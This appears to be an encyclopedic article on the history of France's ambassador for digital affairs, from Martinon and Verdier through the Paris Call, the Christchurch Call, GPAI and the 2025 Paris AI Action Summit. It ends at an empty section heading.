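# France's Ambassador for Digital Affairs and International AI Diplomacy

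## What the post is and how it began, 2005–2018

The French ambassador for digital affairs is a senior official at the foreign ministry in Paris who negotiates for France on cybersecurity, internet governance, online content and artificial intelligence. Adrien Abecassis has held the post since 24 August 2026, with the full title of ambassador for digital affairs and artificial intelligence. President Emmanuel Macron appointed him on the proposal of the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. He was previously director of policy initiatives at the Paris Peace Forum, which runs a yearly gathering on international cooperation, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). David Martinon, Henri Verdier and Clara Chappaz held the post before him.

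In the foreign ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2019*, which covers his first full year in the post, Verdier described the job as mostly coordination. The ambassador works out France's position on an international digital question with other ministries, then argues for it with foreign governments, companies and civil society.

### An ambassador without an embassy

An ordinary French ambassador represents the state in one country or at one international organisation, with powers set out in a decree of 1 June 1979, including the power to negotiate in the state's name. A thematic ambassador is responsible for a subject instead, and no text defines what he or she may do. In *Rapport d'information sur les ambassadeurs thématiques*, the senators Delahaye and Féraud (2020) found that powers and resources depended on papers drawn up for each appointment, above all the mission letter, in which the minister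 sets out the ambassador's tasks. They wanted a decree to define what thematic ambassadors may do. Without one, ministers could expand the digital post for years by adding tasks to the mission letter, without any change in the law.

The practice goes back to 1998, when President Jacques Chirac asked for ambassadors in charge of subjects such as the environment, human rights and organised crime. The first three took office in 2000. There were 27 by 2011 and 16 in October 2017, a month before the digital post appeared. In *Intervention du Secrétaire général à l'occasion de l'audition de contrôle budgétaire* (2020), the foreign ministry's top civil servant told two senators what these ambassadors were for, and twice used digital affairs as an example. It was a priority that did not necessarily have a settled forum for negotiation, and it cut across several ministries, so it needed somebody of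 high rank to coordinate them. Jean-Yves Le Drian, then foreign minister, told the Senate in 2019 that without the title of ambassador, his ambassador for migration could not have met some of the people he needed to see, including heads of state.

Article 13 of the Constitution requires the president to appoint ambassadors by decree in the Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting that the president chairs. The ministry made this the general rule for thematic ambassadors only in 2016. Delahaye and Féraud counted 24 thematic ambassadors in office during 2009. Twelve had no such decree, and some of those twelve held their title only through a note from the minister. By 2020 the ministry was advertising vacancies internally, and a selection panel proposed two candidates to the minister and the president, who did not have to choose either candidate.

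These appointments are therefore ultimately political. In 2017 the deputy Ludovic Pajot asked the government, in *Nomination d'ambassadeurs thématiques*, how it filled these posts. The government replied that ambassadorships are at its discretion, and that the president may choose people from outside the civil service and end an appointment at any time on grounds of general interest. Since July 2020 the normal term has been three years, with an extension possible.

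The digital ambassador answers to the foreign minister and comes under the ministry's secretary general. A July 2020 reform brought the procedures for thematic ambassadors closer to those for ambassadors posted abroad, with an initial meeting for instructions, an action plan, an evaluation, and an end-of-mission report.

### The other offices in the field

The ambassador shares most of the post's subjects with other officials. The president's office, the Élysée, has its own advisers, and Chappaz joined them in September 2026 to handle foreign investment in France, digital affairs and AI, according to FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026). The government also has a minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, under the economy minister. Anne Le Hénanff held that position when she gave evidence in May 2026 to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les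 dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026).

The economy ministry represented France in talks on digital taxation at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. It has also shared France's seat on the governmental committee of ICANN, the body that manages the internet's domain name system, with the foreign ministry. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, has the technical knowledge of cyberattacks, and it joined the ambassador in exchanges with foreign partners on threat analysis, certification and the protection of critical infrastructure. Verdier's report for 2019 also lists the ministries of justice, the armed forces, culture and the interior, the general secretariats for European affairs and for defence and national security, and the state's own IT directorate. The digital ambassador's part in any French agreement on a digital matter may therefore be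 large or very small.

### From internet governance to a digital embassy of one

The post grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments argued there over who should run the internet, and several began to name people to speak for them on the question. *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a note by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, traces France's envoys from that time. Bertrand de La Chapelle became adviser for international negotiations on the internet in 2005. In 2006 he became thematic ambassador and special envoy for the information society, which gave France an ambassador for something like digital affairs eleven years before the date usually given for the post. Richard Boidin, a diplomat with a background in cultural affairs, followed in 2011 with the lesser title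 of special representative.

David Martinon, who was not a digital specialist, revived the post. Born in 1971, he trained at the École nationale d'administration, the school for senior civil servants, and served as deputy spokesman of the foreign ministry. He then worked as Nicolas Sarkozy's diplomatic adviser at two ministries and followed him to the presidency, where he became spokesman in 2007. He went to Los Angeles as consul general in 2008 and later worked on human rights at the French mission to the UN. CyberCercle's speaker biography *David Martinon* dates his appointment as special representative for negotiations on the information society and the digital economy to 3 May 2013.

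At that stage he dealt with internet governance, including who assigns domain names, who sets technical standards and how much say governments have. In October 2015 he became ambassador for cyber-diplomacy and the digital economy, and his brief expanded to include cybersecurity. On 22 November 2017 a decree made him "ambassadeur pour le numérique". According to Renaissance Numérique, his brief also came to cover the regulation of terrorist content and the manipulation of information at this point.

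The only itemised list of his tasks from those days comes from a weak source, a pseudonymous post on a free-software site. *Ambassadeur pour le Numérique* (refreketu, 2017) lists negotiations on cybersecurity and internet governance, freedom of expression online, intellectual property, and help for French digital companies selling abroad. The list fits what the ministry published three weeks later.

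### The strategy of December 2017

On 15 December 2017 Le Drian presented France's first international digital strategy at thecamp, an innovation campus near Aix-en-Provence. He thanked Marine Guillaume, Justin Vaïsse and Martinon for months of work on it (Le Drian, 2017, *Présentation de la stratégie internationale de la France pour le numérique*). Other ministries contributed to the text, the public could comment on it, and Mounir Mahjoubi, the secretary of state for digital affairs, signed the preface with Le Drian. Martinon, the new ambassador, had thus helped draft the strategy that became the programme for his post.

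The foreign ministry's *Stratégie internationale de la France pour le numérique* has three aims:

- An open, diverse and trusted digital world. This covers internet governance, affordable access, languages other than English, disinformation, cybercrime, terrorist use of the internet and respect for international law online.
- A European internet that balances civil liberties, growth and security. Here the ministry put personal data, fair competition and taxation, and European "strategic autonomy", meaning the ability to make one's own choices about technology without being self-sufficient.
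- More influence, attractiveness and security for France and its digital companies.

The strategy gives a diplomatic reason for its third aim, which looks like export promotion. The internet is run by multistakeholder bodies, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. A country's influence in them depends partly on the weight of its companies, and France had few large ones. The ministry still defended this arrangement against states that wanted national control of their networks, while insisting on governments' right to regulate. It also complained that the United States had too large a role in these bodies.

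In 2017 the post mainly covered cybersecurity and the internet, with some economics. Artificial intelligence had no heading of its own and came under the role of algorithms and the mastery of the next "disruptive" technologies.

On security, Le Drian wanted existing law to apply to cyberspace. The local news site Gomet reported that he urged states under cyberattack to go to the UN Security Council, called for the law of war to protect civilians in cyberspace, and ruled out "hack-back", in which a company that has been attacked breaks into the attacker's systems. The general secretariat for defence and national security followed with a review of French cyberdefence in February 2018.

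Le Drian also called the large platforms' handling of disinformation campaigns irresponsible, and assigned Martinon to work with his German and British counterparts to open a direct line to the platforms.

A few months earlier, in August 2017, Denmark had named the diplomat Casper Klynge "tech ambassador" and sent him to Silicon Valley, mainly to represent the Danish state to the big American and Chinese technology companies. Denmark reasoned that these companies had become so powerful that a small state must deal with them much as it deals with other states. Renaissance Numérique calls Klynge the world's first digital ambassador, but it also reports that Portugal appointed an ambassador for cyber-diplomacy in 2016, so the claim depends on whether that post counts. Martinon's post was broader. He stayed at the ministry, negotiated mainly with governments, and dealt with the companies as one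 task among several. Denmark moved somewhat closer to the French model in 2023, when it brought the core of its operation back to Copenhagen and turned it more towards Europe, while keeping a branch in California.

### The Paris Call

Martinon's best-known work, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, came at the very end of his time in the post. Macron presented it on 12 November 2018 at UNESCO headquarters in Paris, during the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly UN discussion meeting that the Tunis summit had created. The first Paris Peace Forum, timed for the centenary of the 1918 armistice, was under way across the city. Vaïsse, one of the three people Le Drian had thanked at thecamp, had founded the Peace Forum that year as an association. Its founding members included the foreign ministry, French research institutes and two foreign foundations.

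The Call was an answer to a blockage. In 2017 a UN group of government experts had failed to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks. France now tried a text that companies and associations could sign as well as states. Its supporters declare themselves willing to work together on nine principles:

1. prevent cyberattacks that do serious or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure, and recover from them;
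2. protect the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that everybody's traffic depends on;
3. strengthen defences against foreign interference in elections by cyberattack;
4. prevent the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage;
5. find ways to stop the spread of malicious software;
6. make digital products more secure over their whole life and supply chain;
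7. support good everyday security habits, or "cyber hygiene", for everyone;
8. take steps to stop companies and other private actors from hacking back;
9. promote the international norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

The eighth repeats the line Le Drian had taken eleven months before. Several of the others have a counterpart in the strategy.

The Call is a declaration, not a treaty, and does not oblige signatories to do anything in particular. It has no deadlines, reporting duty or penalties, and no body judges whether supporters have kept their word. Its wording is also soft. Renaissance Numérique describes principles that invite all actors in cyberspace to collaborate and encourage states to cooperate with business, researchers and civil society. The text does affirm that international law applies online, but that law already bound the states before they signed. A government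 that joins does give up some freedom to argue later that the practices the Call opposes are acceptable.

About fifty states backed the Call at its launch, along with companies including Microsoft, Google and Facebook. The United States, Russia and China, the states with the largest capacity to carry out the attacks in question, declined. By the time of Verdier's report on 2019, the Call had the support of 78 states, 634 companies and trade associations, 343 civil society organisations and 29 public or local authorities. The United States joined in November 2021, but Russia and China did not.

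Renaissance Numérique credits the Call to Martinon in one chapter and to Verdier, working with ANSSI, in another. Martinon seems the more likely, given the dates. A decree of 24 October 2018 named Verdier ambassador nineteen days before the launch, but his own activity report says he took office on 15 December, more than a month after it. Most of the drafting and the canvassing of some fifty governments must have been done before he had the job. He may have helped in the last weeks, since he was then running the state's IT directorate and already knew he would become ambassador. ANSSI does seem to have contributed, and Macron gave the text its public weight. Martinon left the same year to become ambassador to Afghanistan.

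Verdier led the follow-up. In 2019 he promoted the Call at the international cybersecurity forum in Lille and at the second Paris Peace Forum, where he organised an event for the Call's first anniversary. His team also launched and ran a platform where supporters could exchange ideas. Six working groups began in November 2020 and delivered their reports a year later. It is impossible to tell from this programme of meetings and advice whether the Call led any state to attack less or any company to secure its products better. The Call has remained voluntary, and in July 2025 Renaissance Numérique still listed it first among voluntary commitments between governments and private actors, ahead of two later ones in which France played a leading part, the Christchurch Call on terrorist content and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

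## Henri Verdier, the Christchurch Call and the Global Partnership on AI, 2018–2024

Henri Verdier was an entrepreneur and then ran the French state's IT before becoming a diplomat. Born in 1968, he attended the École normale supérieure and earned degrees in philosophy, biology and political sociology. He founded his first internet company in 1995, when, he recalls, France had 15,000 internet users. His Internet Governance Forum biography also lists an e-learning publisher, the data-mining start-up MFG Labs, and Cap Digital, a cluster of digital companies in Paris that he chaired. In 2012 he and Nicolas Colin published *L'Âge de la multitude*, a book about business and government after the digital revolution.

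Verdier joined the administration in 2013 as head of Etalab, the agency that opens government data to the public, and became the state's chief data officer a year later. He then ran the interministerial digital directorate, which coordinates the ministries' IT departments but has no authority over them. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2026), he recalled two projects from that time. The "state start-ups" programme brought fast, small-scale software development into the administration, and Tchap gave civil servants a messaging service. Tchap now costs 11 cents a year per official, against €20 in the best offer he had received from a supplier, though he admitted that comparing a ten-year-old quotation with a mature service was not quite fair. He argued that an organisation that can no longer build software cannot buy it well either, and he continued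 building software as ambassador.

### A mandate with five aims, then four

Verdier took office in December 2018, but according to Renaissance Numérique his mission letter dates only from 3 June 2019. By then he had already negotiated the Christchurch Call, which came out nineteen days earlier. The foreign ministry's report for 2019 sets out five aims and presents them as the scope of that letter:

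1. promote and regulate innovation and the mastery of disruptive technologies, AI in particular;
2. guarantee the security and stability of cyberspace;
3. promote human rights, democratic values and the French language online;
4. strengthen the influence and attractiveness of French digital companies;
5. contribute to internet governance and keep it open and diverse.

The foreign ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2020* lists only the last four. Renaissance Numérique also counts four and also traces them to the June 2019 letter.

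AI remained part of the job. In the later report, the ministry describes innovation, and AI especially, as constantly reshuffling the other four aims, and lists the AI work separately, among tasks that cut across them. The ministry's *Synthèse du rapport d'activité 2020* follows the same plan. Verdier explained the thinking to deputies on 15 October 2020, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2020). On arriving at the ministry, he had drawn a "compass" of its digital diplomacy, with four axes and a centre of expertise in the middle. He said his team was often the first with the technical skill to analyse a new subject such as AI, blockchain or the virtual currency Libra.

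Both versions are based on the same letter, so Verdier probably rearranged the list without a new instruction from the minister. AI was a small part of his work. In 2019 he made 35 trips abroad to more than 20 countries, but his report lists six engagements under the AI aim, two of them round tables.

### How he worked

He started with a staff of three, and had five by October 2020. About fifty other officials at the ministry worked on digital issues, including four who negotiated on international law in cyberspace and two who handled the removal of terrorist content. They answered to their own directors, but according to Renaissance Numérique, Verdier had leverage over them because his public statements committed French diplomacy, so the departments learned to work with him before he spoke. The ministry also named 108 "digital correspondents" in its posts abroad.

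Much of the negotiating was about security. Verdier led the French delegations in two UN groups on the behaviour of states in cyberspace, one initiated by the United States and the other by Russia. He told deputies that both had ended up paralysed. France proposed to replace them with a permanent Programme of Action, which would help states apply the norms they had already agreed. He also held regular cyber talks with individual governments, including Russia's in 2019 and 2020.

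The ambassador could exert influence without formal power, as he did at ICANN in 2020. ICANN was considering the sale of the registry for ".org", the domain that many charities use, to the investment fund Ethos Capital. France could not block the sale under ICANN's statutes, but Verdier's team asked questions, argued against it and won over the European Commission and other member states. ICANN rejected the sale on 30 April. The ministry counts this as a French success, though Verdier gave a good share of the credit to California's attorney general, who had suggested that the non-profit body might owe twenty years of back taxes.

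By Verdier's account, among France's European partners only Germany and Sweden had put one person in charge of all of digital diplomacy, while the others divided it among cyber diplomats, economy ministries and interior ministries. He and his counterparts set up a network of European digital ambassadors, launched in Paris on 12 November 2019, to prepare common positions before international negotiations, though it has no power to commit its members. The network meets formally twice a year and informally every two months, and an inner group of six or seven states coordinates every week.

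In 2019, a small team in Verdier's office released four open-source tools against disinformation, including a detector of suspicious Twitter accounts and a site where volunteers classified political advertisements on Facebook. The office later produced Open Terms Archive, which records every change that large online services make to their terms of use. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate contributed to the project, and the state's platform-analysis unit used it to track the rules of Apple's and Google's app stores.

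### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and injuring 50. He broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to the French Embassy in New Zealand's *Christchurch call*, the stream had some 4,000 views before it came down. Verdier told deputies that in the following week there were a million attempts to repost the video on Facebook and 400,000 on YouTube. He also said that Facebook had spent hours wondering whether the attack counted as terrorism.

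Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May 2019. According to the ministry's report for 2019, Verdier conducted the negotiations with foreign governments and internet companies. In mid-April, a month after the attack, he was in San Francisco for talks with Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft, and with smaller services such as Dropbox and the Internet Archive.

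The Call contains 25 commitments, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*. Its text divides them as follows:

- Governments undertake to address the causes of violent extremism, to enforce their existing laws against terrorist content in line with human rights, to encourage the media not to amplify attacks, and to consider further measures, including regulation.
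- Companies undertake to prevent the upload and spread of such content, to enforce their own rules, to reduce the particular risks of livestreaming, to report publicly on their work, and to review algorithms that may steer users towards extremist material.
- Both undertake to work together, notably on research and on responding to an attack as it happens.

The New Zealand foreign ministry (MFAT), in *Christchurch Call*, describes the Call's commitments as voluntary. Verdier made the Call sound stricter in 2020, when he told deputies that companies had a duty to remove flagged content in under an hour. The Call has no such deadline. The one-hour rule comes from a binding EU regulation that member states were negotiating at the time and adopted in 2021. Verdier's office followed those negotiations.

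France and New Zealand ran the Call together. Verdier's office shared the secretariat, looked for new supporters and planned the follow-up at the UN. From 2020 the two governments held monthly consultations with a network of 44 civil society organisations, two of them French. By the end of July 2020 the Call had the support of 48 states, three international institutions and eight companies. By May 2024, 56 governments and 19 online service providers supported it.

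### What the companies and governments did

The clearest result was a change in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, through which the big platforms coordinate removals. When one platform takes down a terrorist video, a shared database helps the others block copies. After Christchurch, France pressed for the forum's reform, and Verdier travelled to Seattle in August 2019 for a meeting on the subject. The forum gained a permanent staff, its own director (Nick Rasmussen) and an independent advisory committee on which France sits. The ministry presented this as greater independence from the founders, but the same four companies still made up the board in 2020.

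The companies also adopted a joint crisis protocol for removing footage of an attack, which they used after the attacks in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona. On 15 October 2020 Verdier told deputies that the Call's record was entirely positive. The next day a terrorist murdered the teacher Samuel Paty in Conflans-Sainte-Honorine, near Paris. The ministry concluded that the companies' reaction confirmed the progress made but also exposed weaknesses. Verdier spoke several times with Rasmussen and the founding companies about how to fix these weaknesses.

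These are real changes in how companies organise themselves, but they do not show how much terrorist content people still see. In 2020 Verdier's office launched the first review of whether supporters had kept their promises, which relied on consulting the supporters themselves. Verdier told deputies that a yearly report from each social network was no longer enough, and that governments needed to exchange data with the companies to check what was in it. France pursued this in an OECD group on transparency reports. In 2024 Christopher Luxon, New Zealand's prime minister since 2023, said that the Call had "curtailed violent extremism online", but he gave no figure to support the claim.

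### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

Removing a video does not address what led someone to look for it. The companies' promise to review their algorithms was an early step towards addressing this, and the Call's supporters made the issue a priority at its second anniversary in 2021. According to MFAT's *Christchurch Call second anniversary*, they wanted to understand how algorithms, users at risk and extremist networks interact as people are radicalised. This is difficult to study because the companies hold the data, and much of it is private. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft therefore began a project with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways for outside researchers to analyse data without seeing individual records.

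In November 2023 the Christchurch Call's leaders asked France and New Zealand to build a more durable secretariat, according to Scoop's *NZ/France PMs Announce Launch Of Christchurch Call Foundation*. The result, which Macron and Luxon announced in May 2024, was the Christchurch Call Foundation, a non-governmental organisation based in Wellington. The Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* dates its registration to 27 May. New Zealand's public funding stopped on 30 June, and Ardern stayed on in a new role. Abdur Razzaq, who spoke for New Zealand's Muslim federation, told RNZ (2024) that the officials of both countries deserved credit for managing the process until then.

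Private money has sustained the organisation. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* (2024) records a twelve-month grant to support the launch, and GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists revenue of NZ$3.7 million for the 2025 financial year.

By late 2026 much of the foundation's published work was about AI. It has built a test called Elevate, which examines how chatbots respond to a user with a grievance and whether they could help to radicalise that person to violence. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, reports that the foundation's team ran it on 11 chatbots. The same month VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) announced a joint report by the foundation and the VOX-Pol Institute, which studies online extremism. The report's title calls for "threat specific evaluation" in AI safety, meaning tests designed around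 a particular danger such as violent extremism. The foundation, not the French ambassador, now coordinates the work.

### Free expression and enforcement

The United States declined to join the Christchurch Call in 2019, citing freedom of expression, and joined only in 2021. The underlying worry is that fast removal requires a definition of terrorist content, and Verdier himself pointed out that there was no agreed international definition of terrorism. Without one, a government could flag its opponents' speech, and a company in a hurry could delete news reports or evidence of crimes along with propaganda.

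In answer to this objection, the Call requires its commitments to respect human rights, including freedom of expression. Verdier answered it by describing a division of labour in which states do not try to remove whatever displeases them, companies must be open about what they take down, and civil society watches both. This is a reasonable safeguard in countries with independent courts and a free press, but it is much weaker elsewhere because the civil society network can only advise.

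The other complaint is that nobody can enforce the Call. A company can join, loosen its moderation later and face no penalty. This concern became more pressing in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg relaxed Meta's content rules; GiveRadar's list of press coverage includes an article from that month on what his "big pivot" meant for the Call. The best answer is that the Call brought in companies and countries that no single law could reach, while the EU was writing binding rules for its own market. But this makes it very hard to tell how much of any improvement on the platforms is due to the Call and how much to the law.

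### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), the other French initiative of these years, was about AI from the beginning, and Verdier was much less involved in it. France and Canada proposed an international panel of AI experts in 2018, and France developed the idea into the GPAI during its G7 presidency in 2019.

The ministry's two activity reports give different dates for the start of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The first dates its official launch to October 2019, at the Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris. The second gives 15 June 2020, when it was founded by the European Union, France, Canada and twelve other states, including the United States, India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The later date is better, since the 2019 meeting came before GPAI had its founding members in place.

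GPAI was meant to connect governments with AI experts. It was based on the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. Experts from universities, companies and civil society sat in working groups, which two centres supported. The Montreal centre covered responsible AI and data governance, while the Paris centre, at the national digital research institute Inria, covered the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Montreal hosted the first summit online on 3 and 4 December 2020.

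The groups mostly produced reports and pilot projects. In 2021, for example, GPAI published recommendations to governments on using AI against climate change. The same year, its responsible AI group proposed a method for studying, with the companies' cooperation, how recommendation systems affect social media users, the problem the Christchurch Call was also working on. Membership committed governments to taking part but did not oblige them to adopt any recommendation.

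The ministry's wording suggests that Verdier had a larger role in the Christchurch Call than in GPAI. It says he "conducted" the negotiations on the Call, but was "associated" with GPAI and "followed" the talks up to the Paris forum. He also presented the progress of the expert panel at a meeting in July 2019. The report for 2020 mentions the president's support for the project but lists no task for the ambassador beyond the launch and the summit. Inria, a research institute outside the foreign ministry, ran the French centre.

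He was more closely involved in the AI negotiations at the Council of Europe. From 2019 he led the ministry's work on the Council's AI committee, which examined whether a legal framework was feasible, and he prepared the French position with the justice and economy ministries. That process led to the Council's framework convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it.

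GPAI had by then stopped being a separate body. It had shared a secretariat and many of its members with the OECD, which had its own AI committee and experts, so the same governments sent people to two sets of meetings on similar subjects. In New Delhi on 3 July 2024, GPAI and the OECD announced an "integrated partnership" of 44 countries, which kept the GPAI name and gave non-OECD members such as India an equal place. The Franco-Canadian project has since continued as part of the OECD's work on AI.

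## The Paris AI Action Summit and its governance work, 2024–2025

In November 2023 the United Kingdom held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised that before the next summit they would publish plans for managing severe risks from their models.

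France hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit, whereas the British had called theirs the AI Safety Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS took "action" to mean the adoption of AI, and thought Macron wanted to convey optimism instead of risk management. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, told deputies five days before it opened that the aim was to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also said it had a "clear" economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. In the run-up, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and AI projects, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

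### Five envoys under the Élysée

Macron decided to hold the summit and appointed Bouverot, who had co-chaired France's national commission on AI, as his special envoy. Five thematic envoys worked under her, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*:

- Martin Tisné for public-interest AI;
- Sana de Courcelles for the future of work;
- Roxanne Varza for innovation and culture;
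- Guillaume Poupard for trust in AI, which included safety and security;
- Henri Verdier for global governance.

Each envoy led an international working group, and more than 700 people took part in the five groups from the summer of 2024. A steering committee of about 40 countries and international institutions, along with academics, companies and civil society, met five times to set the groups' general direction. The foreign ministry coordinated the contributions of other French ministries. India, which would host the next summit in February 2026, co-chaired the Paris summit and had members in all five groups.

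Verdier remained ambassador throughout, but on this project he was one of five envoys reporting to someone else. His subject was still prominent. The Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024) contains a note to EU ministers in which France named three possible main results for the summit: open and inclusive AI, sustainable AI, and global governance that was clearer and "more inclusive and efficient".

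### What the governance group did

Verdier's group began with the complaint that too many international bodies with too few member countries were making rules for AI. The AI Action Summit's press kit gives three examples: the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers; the summits Britain had started; and an accord against deceptive AI in elections, which a group of companies signed in Munich in February 2024. Some of these frameworks competed. Companies faced strict demands on paper, but no institution was competent to check whether they met them, and smaller firms struggled with rules that differed by region.

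Seven countries, including France, took part in all the main AI governance initiatives, while 119 took part in none (118 according to the United Nations). France had therefore helped to create the large number of initiatives it was complaining about. Verdier had worked on the Hiroshima code with the other G7 governments.

He co-chaired the group with Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's IT ministry. The press kit mentions 70 partners, but Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 52: 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) has the same figures. The members met over seven months and agreed at the outset that "governance" could mean codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, shared good practice or open standards as well as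 regulation. This probably made it easier to keep companies and very different governments involved.

The group's main task was to map the subjects that AI governance should cover. The first part follows the OECD's 2019 principles almost word for word: inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The group then added subjects it thought needed more attention, such as linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI resources. It also gave public infrastructure, open standards and skills the same weight as legal texts and formal commitments. The co-chairs summed this up as "Code is law, infrastructure is politics". The motto suited Verdier, who had spent years building software for the state.

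The group made much less progress on the problem it had started with. Singh and Verdier describe important but "inconclusive" discussions about how to make different countries' standards and policies work together, and how to reconcile international law with national or regional preferences. The co-chairs concluded that the world needed to design a system of AI governance, but admitted that the group had not properly debated this.

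The track's other product was "AI Governance Framework", a review of what international organisations and regional bodies were already doing. The organisations described their own work. The rapporteurs felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check these descriptions, so they did not publish the review. They shared it with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the diplomats carrying out the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation. Neither the review nor the track's short public statement was binding.

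Verdier and Singh hoped their work would be useful at the UN, where governments did go further. General Assembly resolution 79/325 established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Dialogue brought governments, companies, academics and civil society to Geneva for two days in July 2026, as UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported. This was close to the discussion Verdier had wanted, open to every country and to participants outside government. His group may have helped advance the idea but did not originate it, since the Compact had called for such a dialogue five months before the group finished.

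### Verdier on risk and participation

Verdier was sceptical about the danger that had dominated the Bletchley summit. In a May 2024 interview with Polytechnique Insights, *Are we moving towards global regulation of AI?*, he said he did not see an autonomous AI destroying humanity as a real possibility, "at least not with the models that are being developed right now".

He thought the greatest risk was monopoly, because the economy, society and the media could come to depend on a handful of companies that governments were unable to regulate. His remedy was public money for open-source models, so that people could innovate without asking permission. He also worried about deepfakes, cyberattacks and human rights, and pointed out that the same technology that detects cancer could be used to keep part of a population out of airports.

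He was cautious about regulation. He suggested that existing law, including the EU's data protection regulation and the rules on publishers' responsibility, might cover much of what was needed, and he wanted agreement on principles before seeking treaties. In The Journal's *World needs global regulation to manage Artificial Intelligence spread, French expert says*, he called it an oversimplification to treat AI merely as an existential risk, and asked for rules that were "smart and small". He contrasted a seven-page agreement on the Suez Canal with 7,000 pages for the Channel Tunnel. Such brevity is hard to achieve for AI, given the number of subjects his own working group had mapped.

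He gave his fullest public explanation of the summit at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh on 16 December 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #26 High-level review of AI governance* (2024), he said that security was "not just AI becoming crazy and attacking humanity" but also cybersecurity and bias. He said that catastrophic and existential risk "still matters", but that Paris would add sustainability, broad governance and public digital infrastructure to the agenda. He was also concerned that university researchers could no longer reproduce the biggest companies' results.

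He wanted more countries involved, partly for fairness. He argued that a language without its own large language model would disappear as a working language, and that people in emerging economies needed "a seat in the driver's seat", not just a place as consumers. He also argued that if each country or group of countries made its own rules, all of them would be tempted to offer the weakest ones to stay competitive. So although he valued the OECD, he thought its membership too narrow and wanted a "universal conversation" that also included companies, researchers and civil society.

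The difficulty with this second argument is that a race to the bottom can only be stopped if the leading countries and companies agree to slow it, and bringing in a hundred others does not guarantee that. Leydon Shantseko, a youth representative from Zambia, objected at the same session that governments were inviting many heads of state, while young people risked being consulted only after the decisions had been made.

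### The statement, and who signed it

The summit ended with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers civil uses of AI only. It has six priorities:

1. make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
2. ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
3. encourage innovation and avoid concentration of the market;
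4. use AI in ways that are good for work and labour markets;
5. make AI sustainable for people and the planet;
6. strengthen international cooperation on governance.

The signatories also supported a new platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and more research on AI's energy use. On governance, they reaffirmed the dialogue and the scientific panel that the Global Digital Compact had promised. The statement is not binding and has no deadlines or penalties. EU member states had approved it unanimously on the evening of 6 February, as the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records, so most of the wording was probably settled before the leaders arrived.

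The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) lists 58 countries among the signatories, including China and India. The EU and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60, the number given in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, presumably because more joined later.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit declaration. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that AI needed international rules that fostered the technology rather than strangling it, and VOV World's *US, UK refuse to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) gives this as the American reason. The declaration contains no regulation, so Vance seems to have objected more to the European approach in general than to this text.

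The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security, according to CSIS. The first complaint is fair, because apart from the UN plans, the governance passage is mostly a list of subjects to consider. The second is harder to assess. The earlier summits were also limited to civil uses, but civil AI can still threaten national security, for instance by helping people carry out cyberattacks. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* offers a plausible guess at another motive, that Britain feared losing American cooperation with its AI institutes.

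### Current AI and ROOST

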